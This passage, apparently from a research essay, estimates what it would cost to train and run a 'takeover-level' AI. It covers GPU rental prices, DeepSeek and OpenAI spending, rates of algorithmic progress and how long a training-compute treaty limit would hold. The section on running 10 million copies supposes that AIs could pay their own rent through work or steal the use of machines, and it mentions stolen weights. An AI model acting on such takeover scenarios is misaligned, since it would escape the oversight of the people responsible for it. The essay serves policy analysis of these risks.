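The $2.74 comes from an index of completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies, with more weight on larger deals (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The median advertised price in the same week was $3.53, but the index is the better guide for a large training run because big customers rarely pay list price. Both can change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that a different index had risen by 22% in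 a month, to $3.28. Newer chips don't reduce the cost much, since Nvidia's B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 but cost about twice as much on that index, at $6.75 an hour.

MIRI says that 10²⁴ FLOP would cost "around a million dollars", about half the figure in the table. Most of the difference comes from the assumed speed. MIRI's numbers imply that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, as in the sixteen-chip example in the first section, so the run takes 280,000 chip-hours. That costs about $770,000 at $2.74 an hour, or $990,000 at the advertised $3.53. MIRI's figure is reasonable for a developer who can train that efficiently, but real projects often can't reach that speed.

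Utilisation can matter more than the rental price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which has slower links between chips. At rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The paper assumes much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because the model spends most of the training time generating answers. A FLOP costs eight times as much at 5% utilisation as at 40%. As developers move more of their training to reinforcement learning, the same number of FLOP will cost more.

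### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

People use "the cost of a model" for at least four different amounts:

- the final run, which produces the model that the company releases
- all the computation for research, including experiments and failed runs
- staff and data
- the price of buying the hardware, which a developer pays instead of rent

The most famous example of the confusion is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training had taken 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which it priced at $2 each, or $5.576 million in total. It said plainly that this covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the full cost of catching up with the American companies.

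The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips had to average about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, so it was further from the speed that MIRI assumes. At the October 2026 price, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.3 million if the chips ran at DeepSeek's actual rate.

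DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000. This covers only the additional training, so repeating the whole process from scratch would also require the $5.576 million for V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A single H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's price guide. At $30,000 each, 2,048 H100s cost $61 million, not including servers, networking and a building. That is 11 times the reported cost of the run, which used its chips for less than two months, whereas an owner can use them for years. Renting one H100 continuously at $2.74 an hour costs $30,000 over 15 months. Buying is therefore cheaper for a company that keeps its chips busy, but it takes far more money at the start. A secret project may need that money even for a single run, because a cloud company could refuse to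 rent to it.

### Experiments, staff and data

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The total is based on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and counted another $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it used $2 billion for research compute. The total excludes the $1.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on running models for users.

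Most of the $500 million was probably for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI didn't have a good FLOP count for it, so it multiplied the estimated number of chips by the time and the rent:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour

The middle values give about $400 million. The lowest values together give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. The spending totals are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

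Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public:

| Company | R&D compute in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Total spending on research compute was thus four to ten times the cost of the final runs. But multiplying the cost of any planned run by ten would be a mistake, because a company's research in a given year covers many products. About 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs went to a single video generator, which is of little use for a takeover. Denain and Wu also measure compute in dollars, and experiments usually get fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run because chips sit idle between jobs.

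The multiplier should be smaller for developers who follow others. They can read the leaders' papers, pick up rumours, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Knowing that something is possible also saves a lot of searching. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs, as this theory predicts, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for its own training. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. If the theory is right, the first takeover-level AI could cost many times as much as its final run, while a second developer might pay little more than the cost of the run.

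Staff costs are harder to find. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for roughly 30–50% of the development cost of a handful of well-known models, including GPT-4. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, out of $34 billion in total, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times. Its entire compute budget that year was around $17 billion, some of which went on serving users, so several billion dollars of the research and development money probably paid for people, data and other things.

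Data can be cheap or very expensive, depending on whether the developer pays for it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, more than it would cost to rent the computing power used to train Grok 4. A criminal group or a hostile state wouldn't expect to pay such a settlement, but it might still have to pay experts to write training exercises, which it can't simply copy from a website.

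### How fast spending is growing

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They predicted that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their figures include energy and the share of the chips' purchase price that a run uses up, and the total is usually less than the cost of renting the chips. Grok 4's run comes to $960 million at the October 2026 rental price, so the prediction seems to have been about right.

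Training computation has grown faster than its cost. Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as many FLOP to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, which is growth of more than fourfold a year. Developers could afford this because better chips gave them more FLOP per dollar. Training GPT-3 on rented H100s today would cost only about $600,000.

The companies' total budgets have grown even faster. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026 on compute for both research and customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but Anthropic doesn't disclose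 how much was for final training runs.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. At the October rental price, $70.7 billion would pay for about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A final run that used a tenth of that would be seven times the size of Grok 4's, and one that used all of it would be almost four times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The conversion is rough because Anthropic rents and buys several kinds of chip on terms that outsiders don't know, and some of the payments are for equipment that it will use for years.

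### The wage bill for 10 million copies

After training, the developer or the AI has to pay to run it. Suppose that a takeover needs 10 million human-equivalents, the number that one of Cannell's critics thought would probably be enough. Renting H100s for them at $2.74 an hour would cost:

| Hardware for one copy | H100s needed | Rent per copy-hour | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Karnofsky) | 1 million | $0.27 | $24 billion |
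| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 10 million | $2.74 | $240 billion |
| 10 GPUs (Cannell) | 100 million | $27 | $2.4 trillion |

The first two rows assume the chips run at peak speed, so at 40% utilisation the cost would be 2.5 times as high. All three rows assume enough memory and a price that doesn't rise, which is unrealistic. Even the computation in the first row would take about 3% of the world's AI chips.

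In the first row, a year's rent is about half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. A large AI company could pay it, and so could the AIs themselves if they could find work. A skilled remote worker costs an employer far more than 27 cents an hour, and usually more than $2.74. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on computation to serve them. Humans ran the business and found the customers, and training Claude cost extra, but this shows that current models can earn several times what they cost to run. Ten million new workers would push down pay for the jobs they could do, but pay could fall a long way and still cover 27 cents an hour.

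If the AI steals the use of the machines instead, their owner also pays for the electricity. A million H100s drawing 1 kilowatt each would use about $700 million of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Who could pay for training

This table shows the largest run each budget could buy on rented H100s at $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation. In the last column, nine-tenths of the money goes to experiments, roughly as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

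| Who | Budget | FLOP if it all goes on one run | FLOP if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $20,000 | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| Start-up | $141 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Large AI company | $50 billion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Large state | $1 trillion | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The start-up's budget is MiniMax's annual spending on research compute, the large company's is OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, and the state's is about equal to annual US military spending.

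An individual with ordinary savings can't afford a tenth of GPT-3's training, but a millionaire could pay for 10²⁴ FLOP. A start-up could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size and still keep most of its money for experiments, but it couldn't afford a run like Grok 4's. Only the largest companies and richer states can pay for anything near 10²⁸ FLOP. If Byrnes is right about human-like learners, the computation needed would cost at most $120,000, and hardly anyone who knew the algorithm would be stopped by a lack of money.

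At the upper end, the limit is the supply of chips. A trillion dollars would rent 42 million H100s for a year, but the world had only about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, most of them already in use. A state that wanted to spend this much would have to take chips from other users or wait for factories to make more.

Smaller buyers run into shortages too. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and longer contracts typically required a quarter of the price in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent GPUs from cloud companies as demand for Claude and open models rose. Even Anthropic says its customers want more computation than it can supply, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A newcomer with $200 million might therefore spend a year waiting for a cluster it could easily afford.

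Export controls haven't priced Chinese buyers out, though they are meant to make access even harder for them. In October 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported an offer of 128 H100 servers in east China at 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2. With eight chips each, those servers could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month for about $1.5 million in rent, although the offer was for a five-year contract.

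Electricity is a small part of the cost but can cause a long delay. The chips for a run like Grok 4's draw about 185 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts for each box of eight. A hundred days of that power costs about $35 million, less than 4% of the cost of renting the chips. But a new site may wait years for a grid connection of that size, and money only partly solves the problem. Observer mentions a reported $3.4 billion agreement by Anthropic for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not verify.

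Know-how is the hardest barrier to price. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), an analysis for investors, lists accumulated training experience and concentrated research talent among the leading companies' advantages, along with discounts for buying compute in bulk. A rich newcomer can hire some of these researchers, but a secret project would struggle to do so because many of them know each other and would notice who had left. However, DeepSeek published much of its method, and its success shows how quickly a capable team can use what others have learned.

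None of these barriers stops someone who already has the weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a gaming graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do. A developer who thought its AI could take over the world might not release the weights, but someone who stole them might.

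## How fast the requirement falls with steady progress

The prices in the previous section are for the training methods of 2026. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a start-up, and perhaps a hobbyist, should eventually be able to train a model that only the largest companies can afford to train now. Barnett thinks that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. How soon that might happen depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which here includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

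### Fitting a formula

Researchers measure algorithmic progress either by fitting a formula that relates capability to computation and date, or by choosing a level of capability and looking for later models that reach it with less computation.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and assumed that a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and the year:

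loss = E + A ÷ (q × parameters)^α + B ÷ (r × tokens)^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the fit determines the constants A, B, α and β. q and r represent better methods and grow by a fixed percentage each year, so one parameter or one token achieves more in 2023 than in 2012. In the best fit, the computation needed for a given loss halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It therefore falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3.

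The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. But some have better algorithms and data than others, and if those developers also use more compute, the fit can't easily separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a critique by Parker Whitfill potentially devastating. If Whitfill is right, progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

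Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores in place of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. Then they assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from using more computation with the same training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one recipe. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

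This number depends heavily on 12 Llama models. Using only the second generation gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Allowing for statistical error as well widens the range to between 1×, which would mean no progress, and 50×.

### Catching up with an existing model

Scher, a researcher at MIRI, took the simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from December 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The training compute needed falls by 16× a year on the median line, and by 57× a year on an average that gives more weight to levels with more data.

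The individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. xAI probably used far more compute than it needed, since nobody had improved the algorithms tenfold in a week. When Scher leaves out Grok 3 and another model that a reader thought wasteful, the weighted average drops to 44× but the median stays at 16×, so the median is more trustworthy.

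The most informative line is probably the one for 20 points, just below GPT-4's score. It runs from March 2023 to July 2025 and falls by 8.6× a year. Scher also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with around a tenth of the training compute, which works out at a fall of 40× a year.

Some of this progress may not be real, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. The method also follows the lowest compute estimate at each level, so a single underestimate can make a line too steep. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year until Scher corrected a few such errors. Overall, he expects about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. The reader who criticised his method most thoroughly still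 expected the computation needed for one recent level of performance to fall 13-fold in a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, leading models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Benchmarks, catching up | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 |

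The estimates differ partly because Scher's data are more recent and include improvements made after the initial training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs. The leader may also have wasted compute, as xAI apparently did. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much further the best developers would get through better methods if their compute stayed the same. Nobody can observe that directly, because the leaders keep adding compute.

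If somebody has trained a takeover-level AI, the catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon others could do the same. Until then, there is no such model to imitate, so the frontier rate is more relevant. A regulator trying to prevent the first takeover-level AI should therefore not assume that the computation it requires falls by 60× a year.

### How long a limit would last

If progress continues at a constant rate, the time until a run fits under a limit is:

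years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 100 to come within the limit. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 38,000 before one such card could perform the computation in a year.

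| Yearly factor | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until one RTX 4090 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The starting figure is only an example. Each tenfold increase in it delays the date by 2.1 years if the requirement falls 3× a year, but by only seven months if it falls 60× a year. If progress is fast, even a large error in the estimated requirement makes little difference to the date.

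The times for the gaming card are too short even if the rates hold. At 40% of peak speed, the card would need another ten months of progress at 3× a year. Memory is a bigger problem. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the card's 24 gigabytes is enough to train a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2 in 2019. Someone would have to fit takeover-level ability into a model that small, or find a training method that needs much less memory.

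There is also little evidence that any of these rates would hold over a 38,000-fold reduction. Scher's line for GPT-4's level covers a fall of about 150-fold. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) has the longest comparison. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is 600 times cheaper, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper chips account for 6× of this. The remaining 100× comes to slightly less than 2× a year, and some of it came from running the chips more efficiently, which is a limited source of gains because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

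### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 is a small model by today's standards, which may be why the rate for matching it is so low. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 2024 estimate, which implies an improvement of 22,000× over about a decade. They measured how much computation each invention saved by training small models with and without it. Most inventions saved less than half the computation, and together the ones tested reduced it by less than 10×. After adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain an improvement of less than 100× for small training runs.

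Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest by looking at how the savings change with scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target, but only a 29th to reach a harder one. The saving from this one change is around 350× when extrapolated to the typical large run of 2023, which used about 10²² FLOP. Another change whose benefits grow with scale came in 2022, when developers learned that they had been making models too big for the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360× that the researchers can explain.

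Some of the steady 3× a year may therefore come from training bigger models, without new inventions. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2017, invented nothing afterwards, and trained bigger models each year, their efficiency would still have appeared to improve every year compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Someone restricted to small training runs wouldn't get most of these gains.

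Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a limit on training. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, the research group calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept adding compute. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to Transformers. At the slower rate, it would take 7 years for the compute needed for a training run to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to below 10²⁴, and more than 16 years for the run to fit on a gaming card. Forethought concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would work better than MIRI assumed when drafting its treaty.

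The results for large runs call for caution because they are extrapolated over at least four orders of magnitude. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Another reason for caution is that *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether newer methods benefit more from scale and found the effect negligible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's finding but raises the possibility that past improvements favoured large runs partly because developers expected to keep making their runs larger. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at the permitted size, and nobody knows how many they would find.

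Finally, Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of better data, and their study stops at 2023. Epoch AI thinks data explains much of the recent improvement. One reason it gives is that models have kept getting better over the past year without much growth in training compute. Some work on data may help small developers most. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor data helps in small training runs, but keeping all the data works better with enough compute.

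Gundlach's result is therefore a good reason to distrust the column for the gaming card, because a run on one card would be tens of thousands of times smaller than today's large runs. It is weaker evidence against the column for 10²⁴ FLOP, because models trained with about that much computation have recently matched much larger ones, whatever the explanation.

### Cheaper hardware

Better hardware lowers the cost further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4× a year. Byrnes uses 1.3×, from Epoch AI. Gains from algorithms and hardware multiply, so if algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year.

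At the October 2026 rental price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, the cost of an equally capable model would fall to $1 million in 4.8 years, or in 3.9 years if hardware also gets cheaper. If algorithms improve by 60× a year, cheaper hardware would bring the date forward by only about a month.

Training costs can fall sharply when hardware and algorithms improve together. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But hardware prices don't fall every year, and the rent for an H100 has recently gone up.

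Cheaper chips weaken a rule that counts chips, since each new chip can do more. They don't directly weaken a limit on FLOP, because a model still needs the same amount of computation, but they let more people afford the permitted amount. If gaming cards at the same price become 1.3× faster each year, the 9.6 years in the table fall to 7.8.

### More developers and stronger leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

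Suppose one company spends $1 billion on a training run and a start-up can spend $10 million. If costs fall by 3.9× a year, the start-up can train an equally capable model after 3.4 years. By then the company will have trained a newer model, and if that one cost $2.4 billion, the start-up would need four years to match it. As long as the leaders have access to the same improvements and spend more, they should reach each new capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at these companies too, which gives governments some time to prepare before others acquire them. The leaders might also use their better models for defence, for example to find and fix security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models.

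If better algorithms cut costs 60× a year and better hardware cuts them another 1.3×, for a combined 78×, the start-up is only 13 months behind the leader. It doesn't have to wait at all if the leader publishes the weights or a spy steals them.

Even a long lead won't protect people if, as Byrnes fears, the leaders don't use their AI for defence. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he suggests that they might fail to coordinate, that attacking might be much easier than defending, or that they might not try. He compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many powerful institutions could work to stop this research, but most don't, and a few support it.

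Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so much that defenders can't stop an attack even with better models, and they want governments to act early in those cases. They also say that supervising the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". However, a head start doesn't help with defence if the leader's own AI attempts the takeover.

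### Thinking for longer

The rates so far cover only training compute, not the computation models use to think before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which first write out long chains of intermediate steps, improved performance about as much as 10× more training compute would. A reader of Scher's post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without.

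Some of the measured catch-up comes from shifting costs from training a model to running it. Qwen3-30B-A3B was much cheaper to train than the older model it outperformed, but Scher notes that it costs more to use. Its price per token is similar, but it writes many more tokens before it answers.

Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because even long reasoning is usually cheap. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replies that tasks this cheap are still far from catastrophic, and that the cost of running current models does matter on the hardest tasks they can manage.

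A limit on training compute would not cover extra reasoning. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, a million tokens of reasoning take 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. But the compute adds up if a takeover needs many copies. If each task takes 100 times as much reasoning, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a lot of compute, they may only be possible on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

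### Learning from a larger model

Distilling a large model into a small one also makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Ordinary progress, at 3× a year, would take more than three years to reduce training compute by that much.

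The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT. Distillation needs a large model to learn from, so a limit on training compute that prevented the large model would also prevent the distilled copy. But if the large model already exists, a developer who stays under the limit can still benefit from a training run far above it.

Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, which he puts at about 3× a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them. If he is right, the cost would fall more slowly once the largest models stopped improving.

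Developers can also use distillation without a larger model. They let a model reason for a long time, keep its best answers, and train a model to produce similar answers more quickly. The computation then goes into producing the training data, and a rule that counts only the training run would miss it.

### How far behind open models are

A capable open release spares everybody else the cost of training and gives other developers a model to distil from.

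In 2025 the best open models were close behind the leaders. DeepSeek appeared to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, within months. In Scher's wider dataset, which includes less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 was the first model to reach 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model, reached that level less than three months later with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about 1/130 of Grok 4's.

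At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, a developer with a 130th of the leader's compute would be more than four years behind. DeepSeek's lag was much shorter, partly because xAI used so much compute and perhaps because benchmarks overstate followers' abilities, but it is still hard to reconcile with a rate that low. The lag may have grown since, because the leading companies now spend several times as much on computation. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so it leaves out any time the company used the model privately before then.

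## The case for and against a far cheaper kind of AI

The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has so far fallen gradually, as developers improved existing methods. A new paradigm could lower it suddenly. Byrnes expects such a paradigm, and if he is right, estimates of training computation based on language models could be thousands of times too high for takeover-level AI.

### Byrnes's argument

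In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues from the human brain:

1. The cortex uses more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and its connections start out random. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us.
2. This algorithm can do things that language models can't. People start companies and build them up to $1 billion a year in revenue without some other intelligence stepping in to keep the project on track. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one.
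3. Nobody has worked out how the algorithm works. Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other, and the programs based on them are toys. An artificial version is still waiting to be discovered.
4. The curves that relate computation to performance in language models don't apply to it. Even LSTMs and Transformers follow different curves, and they are much more alike than a Transformer and a cortex.

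These premises don't imply a low cost. They are equally consistent with a brain-like algorithm that needs 10²⁶ FLOP on a GPU. For the cost, Byrnes relies on his 2023 calculation of the brain's speed, and he predicts that:

- training human-level AI from scratch will take about one gaming card, and 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022
- getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, where he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions
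- this last stretch will take two years at most
- tens of thousands of people and organisations will be able to train such a system

His hardware figures don't quite agree with each other. A footnote takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the language model of 2022, so 1,000 times less is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Another footnote says that training on a single gaming card might take many months, and that he really expects researchers to use at least ten H100s. He thinks a training run will then take a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak speed, these amount to:

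| Prediction | FLOP | Share of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 1/1,000 |
| Ten H100s for two weeks | 5 × 10²¹ | 1/4,000 |
| One RTX 4090 for ten months | 9 × 10²⁰ | 1/23,000 |

A single RTX 4090 would need 19 years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, and ten H100s would need two months. By Byrnes's 2023 figures, a brain performs between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years. Even on the lower estimate, an AI would have to learn about seven times as efficiently as a person to train on one RTX 4090 in ten months. Byrnes expects some saving, because people spend much of their youth on things that an AI developer wouldn't care about. Still, his claim is more plausible for ten H100s. Renting them for two weeks would cost about $9,000, so needing them instead of one RTX 4090 hardly affects who could afford the training.

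### Why nobody has found it yet

The obvious objection is that somebody would have discovered such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples are weak because few people were looking for those inventions, whereas AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars searching for better algorithms. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better, because a proof would bring a $1 million prize and lasting fame, and a short one could still exist. The objection therefore shows that the algorithm is hard to find, but gives very little indication of how much computation it would need.

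One commenter sees no reason to expect the discovery in the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have been looking for much longer than that. Byrnes guesses it will come 5 to 25 years after 2025. He points out that deep learning was a neglected field as recently as 2012, and that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models.

Another commenter argues that researchers have already tried the alternatives. The non-Transformer language models RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba roughly match the Transformer but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The commenter adds that the neuroscientist Beren Millidge thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. A reply in the same discussion says the bottleneck may come from the whole approach. That seems right, because all of these models learn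 by adjusting weights to predict the next token of a large text collection, so comparing them tests their architectures but not their way of learning. Byrnes gives a similar general answer, that people who call a new paradigm "just" another flavour of machine learning underestimate how different two learning algorithms can be.

A third commenter thinks computation itself was the obstacle until recently. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expects it to cost $30,000 in 2030. If human-level AI becomes possible around the time many people can afford runs of this size, it should come fairly soon. The $200,000 figure assumes very efficient training. At the October 2026 rental price, with chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run costs nearly $600,000, which is still cheap for a company.

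But runs of this size are no longer rare, and none has produced human-level AI. GPT-3's training run in 2020 was this size, and DeepSeek-V3's was about 11 times larger. So a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods people have tried. It also seems that few algorithms would work at this scale, because if many did, somebody would probably have found one by chance.

It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who says the missing ingredient is an idea. Nearly all of the large runs trained language models, so they repeated one experiment many times. A single run at his own figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP costs less than $40,000, which many university groups could pay. But research on a new algorithm takes hundreds of attempts, and that has only recently become affordable outside large companies. The commenter puts the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20% even if current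 progress stalls, which seems reasonable given this evidence.

### Whether language models get there first

If language models become superintelligent before anybody finds an algorithm that needs less computation, the first takeover-level AI will need a large cluster. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, whatever training or software developers add. He declines to argue for this in the post and says we will probably find out soon.

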